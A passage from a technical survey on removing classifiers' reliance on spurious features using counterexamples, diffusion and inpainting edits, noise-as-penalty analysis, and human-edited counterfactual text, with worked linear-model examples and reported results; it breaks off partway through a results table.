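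The classifier had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, starting from ten images of pure noise. After 100 rounds, accuracy averaged 98.6% without counterexamples and 98.4% with one, three or five per correction. The explanations changed more. Slany counted the explanation for a 7 as correct if it highlighted the horizontal bar and not the vertical one. The share of correct explanations for 7s rose from 0.3% without counterexamples to 8.4% with five, while the share for 1s fell from 77.7% to 58.6%. With five copies made by scaling and shifting, the share for 7s was 0%.

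Slany suggests that the model had first learned to recognise only 1s and to call everything else a 7, and that the counterexamples made it consider both digits. That is plausible, but over 90% of the 7s still had explanations that counted as wrong. The measure is strict, because a slightly slanted bar may not register as a bar.

Generating images this way does not require the classifier's gradients, since the autoencoder is a separate model. Slany's system did use gradients for its explanations, but he notes that an explainer such as LIME could be used instead. By contrast, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) leaves the foreground unchanged and perturbs the background with FGSM, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's loss. Finding that direction requires gradient access. A user with query-and-refit access can still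 replace the background with that of another photograph.

*Interactive Explainable Anomaly Detection for Industrial Settings* (Gramelt, Höfer and Schmid, 2024) describes a system for finding defects in metal parts. Its counterexamples are copies of images that zoom in or out on the defect and replace the background with pictures from another collection of metal surfaces. On cast parts, after ten rounds of retraining, accuracy was 92% with these copies, 89% with active learning alone and 82% with randomly chosen images. On weld seams, after seven rounds, the figures were 83%, 75% and 80%. A program that always marked the defect correctly took the place of the user.

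The copies may not account for the whole gain, because Gramelt and colleagues did as well on both datasets by adding real images instead. For each misclassified part, they added the most similar part with the same label and the most similar one with the other label. Combining the two methods reached 93% on the cast parts and 88% on the welds, but the weld results changed by as much as 17 points between rounds, so small differences there mean little. Another problem is that a sound part has no defect to zoom in on. If only defective parts get the foreign backgrounds, the backgrounds become a cue for "defective", just as grey boxes could become a cue for rackets.

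### Inpainting and diffusion editing

Inpainting fills a hole in an image with content that fits its surroundings. Plumb and colleagues offer it as an alternative to the grey box. They cut out an object along its outline, and a neural network fills the hole with background. This leaves less obvious traces than a grey box, though a classifier may still be able to detect them.

Newer systems use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. To edit one region, the program adds noise only there. If M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, and z₀ is a compressed version of the original image, the noisy version is

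z = (1 − M)·z₀ + M·(√a·z₀ + √(1 − a)·ε),

where ε is noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The first term preserves everything outside the region. A text prompt then guides what the model paints inside it.

In *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025) apply this to Waterbirds, a benchmark where most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They start with the images on which the classifier has the lowest loss, since these probably follow the spurious pattern. A segmentation model outlines the bird, and the diffusion model paints a bird of the other class in its place. For example, a landbird on land becomes a waterbird on land, labelled "waterbird". Yazdan Parast and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on the worst group, the combination of bird and background where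 the classifier does worst.

These images are the reverse of counterexamples, because they keep the background and change the label. Swapping the mask would give true counterexamples, because the diffusion model would paint a different background but leave the bird, and therefore the label, unchanged. Both versions produce the rare combinations of bird and background that the training set lacks. Keeping the bird makes the label more reliable, since a diffusion model may fail to paint a convincing waterbird.

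Yazdan Parast and colleagues filter out such failures with two checks. The first discards an edited image if the classifier still gives the old class at least its average probability for that class, which suggests that the bird has hardly changed. This check needs only predictions. The second keeps an image only if the painted region contributes enough to the new prediction, as measured with integrated gradients, an explainer that needs gradient access.

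Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, try to avoid flagging by hand. Their method identifies image regions that a trained classifier wrongly attends to, then generates new training images based on those regions. They report that it reduces reliance on spurious features in datasets from three domains. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) uses a diffusion-based editor to search for changes that alter the classifier's prediction, and a teacher then decides which results to keep as counterexamples.

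### Four assumptions, and where they fail

All these methods assume that an edit can change the flagged feature without changing the relevant ones. This is difficult in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, when the task is to decide whether a person is blond. Most of the blond people in the data are women with long hair. Hair length is spurious here, but painting out the hair also removes its colour, which determines the label. No mask can separate length from colour, because they occupy the same pixels. An image editor might be able to shorten the hair and preserve its colour.

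Plumb and colleagues tried another way to avoid using masks. They trained a linear classifier to detect people from the racket model's internal representation of an image, then edited the representation to add or remove a person. Balanced average precision rose from 79.9% to 81.0%, about the same as with edited pictures. But this method requires access to the model's internals, which query-and-refit access doesn't provide.

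Another assumption is that the edit doesn't change the true label. In Slany's example, rotating the decisive part of a 7 can make it look like a 1, but the program that makes the copies still labels it "7". A program that makes thousands of copies may produce many such errors. In Gramelt and colleagues' factory images, even blacking out an area can be unsafe, because a black spot on a metal part may look like a defect. If someone hides an irrelevant mark on a sound part this way and keeps the label "sound", the model may learn to classify parts with dark holes as sound.

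Teso and Kersting avoided this problem in their experiment with small colour images by recolouring flagged pixels only in colours consistent with the label, which they could do because they knew the exact rule behind the labels. For photographs, someone has to check the result. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a simple interface that shows a person the original beside the edited image and lets them accept or discard the edit.

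The edited image should also be plausible, meaning that it resembles the images the model will be used on. Masking can make it implausible even when the generator works well. In Slany's method, the user marks the decisive pixels on the original image, but the autoencoder may draw the digit in a slightly different place. The mask then cuts off part of the new digit or lets in pixels it should have hidden.

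It is less clear how much plausibility matters. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that training on plausible counterfactuals reduced reliance on spurious features far more than training on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that alter a prediction without looking like anything meaningful. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 12% higher than with ordinary training. This evidence is indirect, because the counterfactuals were made to change a model's prediction. However, Teso and Kersting's random patches worked well even though they look like nothing in a real clothing catalogue. An implausible edit probably does the most harm when a model can use it to identify a class, or when edited images outnumber real ones so heavily that accuracy on real images suffers.

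Finally, the flag has to cover the whole feature. Suppose a user flags only half of the 4×4 patch in Decoy MNIST, and a program randomises those eight pixels in many copies. The other eight keep their original shade, which reveals the digit in every original and copy, so the model can fit all the training images perfectly using the unflagged half, however large c is. Flags that come from an explainer can easily miss part of a feature. On an uncorrected network, LIME marked about 60% of the patch's pixels as important, so a user who flagged only those would leave about six of the sixteen untouched.

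Rough flags can still help. In a set of skin-lesion photographs, coloured stickers were correlated with the diagnosis, but nobody had outlined them. Plumb and colleagues located the stickers automatically by clustering superpixels, which gives noisy outlines. Balanced average precision rose from 71.0% to 76.4%, although the test included some edited images because too few malignant lesions had stickers. A user who is unsure of a feature's outline can draw a larger flag. This does almost no harm on Decoy MNIST, where the patch is surrounded by empty background, but on a horse photograph, a box large enough to be sure of covering the tag may also cover the horse's legs.

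## Why added examples reduce reliance, and why some remains

A model that relies on a flagged feature will fit some of the counterexamples badly, and giving the feature less weight reduces this error. For linear models, we can calculate how much the weight falls. The calculations also show why a correction often reduces the feature's influence without eliminating it.

### Two counterexamples on the margin

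Teso and Kersting justify CAIPI's copies with an argument about linear max-margin classifiers, better known as support vector machines (SVMs). An SVM computes a score w·x + b, where w contains one weight per feature and b is a constant, and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of the score. Training finds the shortest weight vector w for which every training example satisfies

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1.

Examples for which the two sides are equal lie on the margin, and they alone determine the solution.

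Each copy adds another constraint of this kind. Suppose that two copies of the same input, x₁ and x₂, both lie on the margin. They share the label y, so w·x₁ + b and w·x₂ + b both equal y. Subtracting one from the other gives

w·(x₁ − x₂) = 0.

The weight vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the copies. If the copies differ only in the flagged feature, that feature's weight must be zero.

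Take two training points, (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. The first number is the useful feature and the second is the flagged one. The SVM gives both features a weight of ½. Now add a copy of each point with the flagged value reversed: (1, −1) with label +1 and (−1, 1) with label −1. The weights become 1 and 0. Here each original and its copy both lie on the margin, so one copy works as well as two. A thousand more duplicates of the originals would make no difference, because they only repeat constraints the solution already satisfies.

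The argument depends on a linear model, data that a linear model can separate perfectly, and two examples on the margin. The last condition can easily fail. Suppose the training set also contains the point (4, 1) with label +1, and the user corrects only this one. With the old weights of ½ and ½, the copy (4, −1) has a score of 1.5, which already satisfies its constraint, so adding it any number of times doesn't change the weights. Teso and Kersting suggest generating only the copies that influence the current model. A user who can read the model's scores could approximate this by keeping the copies that the model misclassifies or only just gets right.

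Removing several flagged features takes more copies. Forcing m separate weights to zero requires m independent differences, and therefore at least m + 1 examples on the margin. The 4×4 patch in Decoy MNIST has sixteen weights, so it needs at least 17 examples. If every copy gives the whole patch a single new shade, all the differences point in the same direction, and only the sum of the sixteen weights has to be zero. That is enough to remove the patch's influence as long as real patches also have one shade throughout.

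The classes may also not be separable. *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?* (2019) finds that adding many copies with large random perturbations can make them inseparable. CAIPI's copies change only the flagged features, so the classes stay separable if the remaining features separate them. On real data those features often don't, and the SVM has to allow some constraints to be violated, with a penalty for each violation. The copies then no longer have to lie exactly on the margin, so the flagged weight can shrink without reaching zero.

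### The "colors" experiment

Teso and Kersting tested how corrections affect SVMs, using Ross and colleagues' small colour images, on which the corner rule and the top-row rule always agree. The SVM received one feature for each of the 300 pairs of pixels, recording whether the two had the same colour. The corner rule depends on six of these pairs and the top-row rule on three.

Teso and Kersting chose each rule in turn as the correct one. A simulated annotator flagged every pixel that LIME highlighted but the chosen rule did not use, and those pixels were recoloured in the copies. To see which rule the SVM had learned, they expressed its weights as a mixture of the ideal weights for the two rules, plus a remainder.

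The result depended on how the SVM measured the length of w. An L2 SVM, the standard kind, minimises the sum of the squared weights. An L1 SVM minimises the sum of their absolute values, which favours solutions where most weights are exactly zero. Without corrections, the L1 SVM leaned towards the top-row rule, which needs fewer pairs. Corrections favouring the corner rule moved it clearly towards that rule, and corrections favouring the top-row rule made it learn that rule faster. The corrections hardly changed the L2 SVM, which continued to use both rules. Teso and Kersting attribute this to the corrections not constraining it enough.

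The two-point example shows how this can happen. Suppose the originals' constraints must hold, but the SVM may violate the copies' constraints with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of shortfall. In the L1 SVM, the weights (½, ½) and (1, 0) both have a weight penalty of 1, so even a small penalty on the copies' shortfall makes (1, 0) the best choice. In the L2 SVM, the weight penalty is 0.5 for the equal split and 1 for (1, 0), so the shortfall penalty has to outweigh this increase to move all the weight off the flagged feature. The total penalty is lowest at (0.6, 0.4), where the flagged feature loses only a fifth of its weight.

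A user with query-and-refit access may therefore get more from the same corrections by choosing a different type of model, if the training service offers a choice. However, an L1 penalty favours the rule that needs the fewest features, which may not be the correct one. The favoured rule also differs between models. In Ross and colleagues' experiments on the same problem, a neural network always started with the corner rule.

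### Random changes as a gradient penalty

For models trained with squared loss, another argument applies whether or not the classes are separable. Let f(x) = w·x + b be a linear model, and make a copy of x by adding random noise δ to feature j. If δ has mean zero and variance s², the expected loss on the copy is

E[(y − f(x) − w_jδ)²] = (y − f(x))² + s²w_j².

The cross term disappears because the average of δ is zero. In a linear model, the input gradient for feature j is the weight w_j. Training on noisy copies therefore has the same expected effect as penalizing the squared input gradient, without anyone having to compute a gradient. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) describes this equivalence as exact for linear regression. When the noise affects every feature, the penalty is the one used in ridge regression, a standard method that shrinks all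 weights.

The mean-zero condition matters because an edit that changes feature j by a nonzero average m adds another term to the expected loss, −2m·w_j(y − f(x)). This term can push the weight up or down, depending on the model's errors. Painting every flagged patch black is an example of such an edit.

Keeping the original examples alongside their noisy copies weakens the penalty. *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies* (Hagiwara, 2022) shows that K noisy copies per original give an average penalty of K/(K + 1) times the full strength, so one copy gives half and four give 80%. Even unlimited copies can't raise the penalty above its full strength of s²w_j², because a copy with a little noise still contains most of the original value.

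Hagiwara's analysis assumes that training draws new noise in every pass through the data, whereas CAIPI adds fixed copies. In his experiments, fixed copies had a similar effect only when there were more examples than weights. With more weights than examples, the model fitted the particular noise in the copies. He also found that adding copies can speed up training, since each pass then contains more updates. After the same number of passes, a model trained with copies has therefore effectively trained for longer than one trained without them. Training a third model with the same number of unedited duplicates would separate the effect of the edits from the effect of longer training.

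For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues found that each input contributes to the penalty from added noise in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Spurious features often make predictions confident, so small amounts of noise penalise them least on the inputs where the model relies on them most. The formula is approximate and somewhat underestimates the penalty for very confident predictions.

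Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, extended the argument to smooth non-linear models such as neural networks. For small noise, we can expand the model's output to second order:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δf′ + ½δ²f″,

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to feature j. Squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives

E[loss] ≈ (y − f)² + s²(f′)² − s²(y − f)f″.

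The middle term is the gradient penalty again. The last one depends on the curvature of the model and can be negative, so it isn't a proper penalty. (Bishop's printed equation gives the curvature term an extra factor of ½, which does not come out of the expansion but does not affect his conclusion.)

Bishop showed that the curvature term can be dropped near the best solution. With squared loss, the best prediction for an input is the average label of all inputs like it. Near that solution, the errors y − f average to nearly zero, even though individual errors can be large. The curvature term therefore vanishes too, apart from corrections that are negligible when the noise is small. The argument requires plenty of data and a model flexible enough to reach those average labels.

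Most counterexamples make large changes, and for these the equivalence can fail completely. Suppose that a flagged feature v is always +1 or −1 and equals the label, and a model has learned f = tanh(10v). This curve is steep near 0 but almost flat at both values of v. Its gradient at v = 1 is about 0.00000008, so a gradient penalty at the original inputs adds less than a trillionth to the loss, even at strength 100. A counterexample that changes v from 1 to −1 but keeps the label does expose the model's reliance on v, because the prediction reverses and the squared error is 4.

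### A worked example with two features

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, equally often. A useful feature u equals y plus noise with variance 1, and a spurious feature v equals y exactly. The model predicts y as a·u + b·v, with a and b chosen by least squares. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a similar model with Gaussian features. It points out that a learner with data from only one source can't tell the two kinds of feature apart, because both relate to the label in similar ways.

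We keep the originals and add c copies of each. A copy has the same u and y, but its v is +1 or −1 at random. In the copies, v is unrelated to the label, so over the enlarged training set the average of v·y is r = 1/(1 + c). The average of u·v is also r, the average of u² is 2, and the averages of v² and u·y are both 1. The least-squares solution satisfies

2a + r·b = 1 and r·a + b = r.

With k = 1 − 1/(1 + c)², the weights are

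a = k/(1 + k) and b = (1 − a)/(1 + c).

*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) gives a general formula for two features, which leads to the same answer. The table's last column shows how often the prediction has the right sign on new inputs whose spurious feature points to the wrong class, assuming Gaussian noise in u.

| Copies per original | Share of training examples where v = y | Useful weight a | Spurious weight b | Accuracy when v is misleading |
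|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 63% |
| 3 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.13 | 77% |
| 5 | 58% | 0.49 | 0.08 | 80% |
| No limit | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 84% |

The first copy produces most of the reduction in reliance, and each further copy adds less. Test accuracy in Teso and Kersting's Fashion MNIST experiment followed the same pattern. It rose sharply to 82% with one copy per image, then only to 85% with three and 86% with five.

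With five copies per original, v still equals the label in 58% of the enlarged training set, so using it a little reduces the training error. The least-squares solution uses v by the amount that minimizes this error, so the remaining reliance comes from the data, not from a failure of training.

How much weight remains also depends on how noisy the useful feature is. With one copy per original, the spurious weight is 0.29 when the noise in u has variance 1, but it would be 0.06 with variance 0.1 and 0.42 with variance 4. Kaushik and colleagues derived the same tendency in models where a feature causes the label. In these models, measurement noise on that feature shifts weight to the spurious one, and adding noise to the spurious feature shifts weight back. They argue that a network's imperfect internal representation of a feature has a similar effect to measurement noise. If so, displacing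 a tag would take more counterexamples when the useful cue is hard to extract, such as the shape of a horse, than when it is easy to extract.

As with the grey patches, always choosing a different value works faster than choosing at random but can overcorrect. If each copy has the opposite value of v, one copy per original reduces the spurious weight to zero, but three copies per original make it −0.29.

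### Unchanged originals dilute the correction

The table assumes that the user corrects every training input, but in an interactive procedure people usually inspect only a small fraction. Suppose they flag v in 1% of the inputs and add five copies of each. The training set then has 0.05 added copies per original, so c = 0.05 in the formula. The spurious weight falls from 1 to 0.87, and the useful weight is only 0.09, so a misleading v still determines practically every prediction.

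This happens because v still equals the label in the other 99% of the originals. An input that doesn't contain the flagged feature does much less harm. Suppose v is zero in 99% of the inputs, as with a rare copyright tag, and the user corrects every input where it does appear. The spurious weight then falls from 0.50 to 0.08, almost the same as with five copies of everything. Covering every occurrence of a feature therefore matters more than covering a large share of the dataset, which is a good reason to flag features by rule where possible.

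If we instead use a gradient penalty, adding λ·b² to the average loss on the originals and using no copies, the spurious weight is 1/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 100, this is about 0.005, far below the 0.87 we got with the copies.

Most of that difference comes from the strength of the correction. The expected loss on a copy with a random v is

E[(y − a·u)²] + b².

With c copies per original, the training loss therefore contains the same kind of penalty, c·b², plus a term that rewards accurate prediction from u alone. In this example, the copies have roughly the effect of a penalty of strength c, so a hundred copies per original would reduce the spurious weight to about 0.005, as the penalty of strength 100 did above.

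Dilution can weaken gradient penalties too. The figure of 0.005 assumes that the penalty applies to all inputs, or that we average it over only the flagged ones. In Ross and colleagues' loss, unflagged inputs add to the prediction error but not to the penalty. So if only 1% of inputs are flagged, a nominal strength of 100 is effectively 1, and the spurious weight is ⅓.

The penalty has a practical advantage because its owner can increase λ from 100 to 10,000 by changing one number. The user would need about 10,000 copies of each flagged input to achieve the same effect, or about a million extra examples for a dataset of 10,000 inputs with 100 flagged.

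### Replacing originals and reweighting copies

If the user has flagged every input, replacing each original with one randomised copy is enough to bring the weight on v to zero on average, because v no longer predicts the label. But if only 1% of inputs have flags, replacing those originals with five copies each leaves the spurious weight at 0.87, because the other 99% stay in the training set unchanged. Replacement also removes real images from the training set, which is a loss if the edited ones look artificial.

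Giving the copies more weight works even when flags are rare. Only the total weight of the copies relative to the originals matters, so one copy with a weight of 100 has the same effect as 100 identical copies. In the example with 1% flagged and five copies each, a weight of 100 raises the effective c to 5 and reduces the spurious weight to 0.08. Many training services accept example weights, and users can duplicate rows in those that don't.

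Ross and colleagues' colour experiment shows a similar effect with a gradient penalty. Their network needed about 1,000 flagged examples, or 5% of the dataset, to switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule, but 50 were enough when every training batch included flagged examples. The switch was also gradual, and the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of penalty strengths and numbers of flagged examples.

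Weighting the copies heavily means the model learns how to use the useful features from effectively fewer inputs, because all copies of an input share those features. Suppose ten of 1,000 inputs are flagged, and each has five copies with a weight of 100 per copy. Those ten inputs and their copies then account for more than four fifths of the total weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the total weight of each input and its copies, the model learns how to use the useful features from the equivalent of about 14 inputs instead of 1,000. Any mistake in the ten labels or the edits also has more influence on the model. It is safer to flag more inputs first and then use weights to make up the rest.

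Another way to avoid dilution is to train the model to give the same output for an original and its altered copy. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) studied this method in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*. In a linear model, it requires w·(x₁ − x₂) = 0, the condition from the margin argument, even if neither example lies on the margin. In the two-feature example, a single flagged input would be enough to set b to zero, because all inputs share the same weights.

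Yang and colleagues compared the equality requirement with only adding the altered copies, using linear regression with N examples and d features. If the alterations cover q dimensions and the label noise has variance σ², the expected excess error is (d − q)σ²/N with the equality requirement and (d − q + q′)σ²/N with added copies, where q′ lies between 0 and q and depends on the alterations. One of their simulations had 50 examples, 30 features, alterations in 25 dimensions and σ² = 1. For these values, the formulas give an expected excess error of 0.1 with the equality requirement and between 0.1 and 0.6 with added copies.

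These results are for features unrelated to the label, so they show how quickly a model learns to ignore irrelevant features but provide less evidence about shortcuts. The method also requires a new term in the loss, which query-and-refit access doesn't allow. If some edits change the true label, strict equality would teach the model an error, so Yang and colleagues use a weaker requirement with an adjustable strength.

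### Ignoring the feature only when it looks altered

A linear model has one weight for the spurious feature, so any change the copies make to that weight also applies to the originals. A more flexible model, such as a neural network, can treat copies and originals differently if it can distinguish them.

To see why this is a problem, suppose the editing software leaves a trace, such as a faint edge around the region it changed. Take the two-feature example with five copies per original, and compare two rules:

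- Always predict u/2 and ignore v. The average squared error is 0.5 on originals and copies alike.
- Predict v if there is no trace, and u/2 if there is one. The error is zero on the originals and 0.5 on the copies, which averages to 0.42.

The second rule fits the training data better, so training favours it. But new images have no trace, and on them the rule depends entirely on the spurious feature. If v is random in use, the rule's accuracy is 50%, the same as before the correction. More copies don't solve the problem, because even with 99 per original, the second rule's average error is 0.495, still below 0.5. Heavier weights don't help either, because they are equivalent to more copies.

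If there is no trace, the model can't apply a separate rule to originals, because a copy whose random v happens to equal the label is indistinguishable from an original. With five copies per original, even the best possible classifier of any form would rely on v about as little as the linear model does. The danger therefore comes from anything that identifies the copies, such as a fill colour that never occurs in real images. A very flexible model might also memorise the few inputs that the user flagged.

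One precaution is to put every original through the same editing process, writing its own value back into the flagged region. All training images then have the editing trace, so it no longer separates originals from copies. New images should go through the same process before classification, because the model was trained only on images with the trace.

The fault is also easy to miss in testing. If a user checks the corrected model by changing the flagged feature in test images with the same software, those images also have the trace, so the model ignores the feature in them and appears corrected. A more reliable test uses unedited images in which the feature naturally differs, such as horse photographs without a copyright tag and photographs of other subjects with one.

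## Text classifiers and reward models

Any random shade is a valid replacement for a grey patch in a decoy dataset. Words are harder to replace, because a random substitute usually produces nonsense and may change the meaning. Researchers working with text therefore delete words, ask people to rewrite passages, or get replacements from a language model or topic model.

### Contrast examples

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used the words that justify a label rather than the words a model should ignore. An annotator labels a film review and highlights the phrases that support the label, called rationales. A program then copies the review and deletes one rationale to create a contrast example, which the classifier should label with less confidence than the original.

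For a linear SVM, let x be the word features of the original, v those of the contrast example, and y the label, +1 or −1. The requirement is

y(w·x − w·v) ≥ μ(1 − ξ),

where μ is the desired drop in the score and ξ, which can't be negative, allows a shortfall. Training minimises

½‖w‖² + C·Σξᵢ + C′·Σξᵢⱼ,

where the ξᵢ are the shortfalls on ordinary examples, the ξᵢⱼ are those on contrast examples, and C and C′ set their costs.

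The vectors x and v differ only in the deleted words, so w·x − w·v is the total contribution of those words to the score. The constraint therefore sets a minimum contribution for the words that the annotator marked. If μ is 0.5 and a phrase in a positive review contributes only 0.2, then ξ must be at least 0.6, which adds a penalty to the training objective unless the phrase is given more weight.

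Dividing the constraint by μ turns it into an ordinary SVM constraint on the vector (x − v)/μ. Zaidan and colleagues could therefore add these vectors to the training set, give them their own example weight, and use standard SVM software that accepts feature vectors. The method doesn't work with a service that accepts only documents, because each added vector is a scaled difference between two documents, not a document itself.

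The researchers tested the method on 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Marking rationales in only 800 of those reviews achieved most of that gain, reaching 91.7%. In a timing study, three of the four annotators took roughly twice as long to mark rationales and a label as to mark a label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain shows that rationales help a model learn sentiment, but not that they remove a shortcut.

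### The newsgroup test of CAIPI

For their newsgroup experiment, Teso and Kersting adapted this idea to irrelevant words. Their program deletes words that LIME highlights but the user considers irrelevant, and the shortened message keeps its label. Unlike with a contrast example, the prediction should stay the same after the change. If the model already classifies the shortened message confidently and correctly, training on it has little effect on the deleted word's weight, as with the SVM copies that already satisfied their constraints.

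Teso and Kersting trained a logistic regression model to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 Newsgroups, a standard text collection. They removed headers and footers, kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and reduced these to their stems. Statistical feature selection marked about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated annotator treated the rest as irrelevant. The model trained with corrections gave consistently better explanations than the model trained without them, both for posts sent to the annotator and for test posts.

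That result shows that CAIPI can move a model towards a chosen list of words. It is weaker evidence that CAIPI can remove a shortcut, because deleting the headers had already removed the best-known shortcuts, such as "Posting". The list may also have contained spurious words, because feature selection favours words that help predict the label, which can include the name of a frequent poster.

### Replacing words with the help of topics

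Kiefer, Hoffmann and Schmid (2022), in *Semantic Interactive Learning for Text Classification*, describe several weaknesses of correction by deletion. Deleting a word teaches the model what to ignore but not what to use instead. It also leaves words with similar meanings in the text. In a news report about interest rates, LIME scored "rate", "rates" and "discount" separately, so deleting one would leave the other two. The shortened text may also be unlike any real document. CAIPI makes copies only after correct predictions, which may be rare when active learning selects the inputs the model is least certain about.

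Their alternative, SemanticPush, uses a topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and a document is a mixture of topics. One topic learned from news articles gives high probability to "Iraq", "Baghdad", "nuclear" and "military". If θₜ is the share of topic t in a document and βₜ(word) is the probability of a word within that topic, then the probability of drawing the word is

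P(word) = Σₜ θₜ · βₜ(word).

Changing the shares θ and drawing new words produces a document with a different mixture of subjects.

SemanticPush also explains predictions by topic, grouping words such as "rate", "rates" and "discount". If the prediction is right but relies on irrelevant topics, the program removes their words and adds words from relevant topics that the model missed. If the prediction is wrong, the program generates documents for both the true class and the predicted one. For example, a classifier assigned a report about the sale of a gold-mining company to "gold" instead of "acquisition". The new "acquisition" documents contain more words about mergers and fewer about assets and deposits, while the new "gold" documents do the opposite. These documents change relevant features as well as irrelevant ones, so they are not strict counterexamples.

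Kiefer and colleagues compared SemanticPush with active learning, CAIPI and an extended CAIPI that also generates documents from relevant words after wrong predictions. They used 127,600 short AG News articles in four classes and 7,857 Reuters reports in ten. Training started with 1% of the data and ran for 200 rounds. The main classifier was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, so it has no useful input gradients.

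With XGBoost, SemanticPush had the best F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) on both datasets and reached about 90% of its final score within 50 rounds. With a linear SVM, it led only in the early rounds. The original CAIPI did not consistently beat active learning, but the extended version did better. The table shows what share of the relevant words LIME found after training.

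| Data and classifier | Active learning | CAIPI | Extended CAIPI | SemanticPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, XGBoost | 69.0% | 68.3% | 68.5% | 71.1% |
| Reuters, XGBoost | 74.1% | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.8% |
| Reuters, SVM | 78.6% | 78.5% | 78.8% | 79.6% |

CAIPI's explanations were no better than those of plain active learning, which contrasts with Teso and Kersting's newsgroup result. The gains from SemanticPush were small, and they may come from the simulated expert's knowledge rather than from more realistic text. The expert was a logistic regression model fitted to all the available data, while the classifier started with 1% of the labels. SemanticPush passes on more of the expert's knowledge than CAIPI does, because it adds relevant words instead of only deleting irrelevant ones. The extended CAIPI's better performance fits this explanation.

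Documents drawn from a topic model also have no grammar. This doesn't affect a classifier that only counts words, but a model that processes whole sentences could easily learn to recognise the generated documents. Kiefer and colleagues plan to use a language model to check the generated text. Their method also requires someone who can build a good topic model, which includes choosing the number of topics. They settled on 13 for AG News and 100 for Reuters.

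### Pairs edited by people

People can write more natural text than a topic model can. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The new review had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

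The researchers call the rewritten review a counterfactual, but here the edit changes the true label, whatever a model predicts. It also differs from a counterexample, which keeps its label. The edited reviews still weaken shortcuts because the editor leaves irrelevant words alone. Suppose "horror" occurs in 80 negative reviews and 20 positive ones. If every edited review keeps the word, the edits add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews. "Horror" then occurs in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts the label.

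This method does not require anyone to flag "horror." With one edited copy per original, every word the editors leave alone appears equally often under both labels, however strongly it was associated with one of them before.

The table shows accuracy on original and edited test reviews for an SVM and for BERT, a language model trained in advance on a large amount of text.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, edited | BERT, original | BERT, edited |
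|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,700 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| About 1,700 originals and their edited copies | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The SVM trained only on original reviews performed close to chance on edited ones. Adding the edited copies to the training data fixed this, and accuracy on original reviews was less than two points lower than with a training set of the same size made up only of originals. However, the edited test reviews came from the same process as the edited training reviews, so a model could also do well by learning the editors' habits. The edits did show such habits, since BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones with 77.3% accuracy.

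Reviews from other sources are a better test. On Yelp reviews, training on edited pairs instead of the same number of original reviews raised the SVM's accuracy from 81.8% to 87.6% and BERT's from 85.3% to 89.4%. The edited pairs also did better in almost all the other comparisons, which also used Amazon reviews and Twitter posts.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited data for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should have to guess, but one trained on 8,300 original examples was right 60.2% of the time. A model trained on the same number of examples, most of them edited, was right 44.0% of the time, much closer to the 34.7% from always choosing the most common label.

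The edits were expensive. In pilot studies, one review took about five minutes, and the whole project cost $10,778.

### What the editors leave out

The balancing that neutralises "horror" also neutralises useful words that editors never change, as Joshi and He argue in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one example, the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating pizza. An editor can make the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" contradict the premise by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then occurs with both labels, so a simple model learns to ignore it. That model will fail when another example changes "two" to "three".

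Joshi and He prove for a linear model that incomplete edits can be worse than none. Suppose the useful and spurious features are equally informative, and the edits cover a share s of the useful signal. They state that the edits increase the error if s is below about 77%. Calculating from their definitions gives an error of (1 − s)/(2(1 + s)) with edits and 1/6 without, which puts the threshold at 50%. With either threshold, editors who always change the same few features can increase the error.

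The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sets of 1,400 inference examples. Each edited set contained 700 originals and 700 copies with one type of edit. The table shows accuracy on test examples with different types of edit.

| Edits in training | Tested on replaced words | Tested on insertions | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
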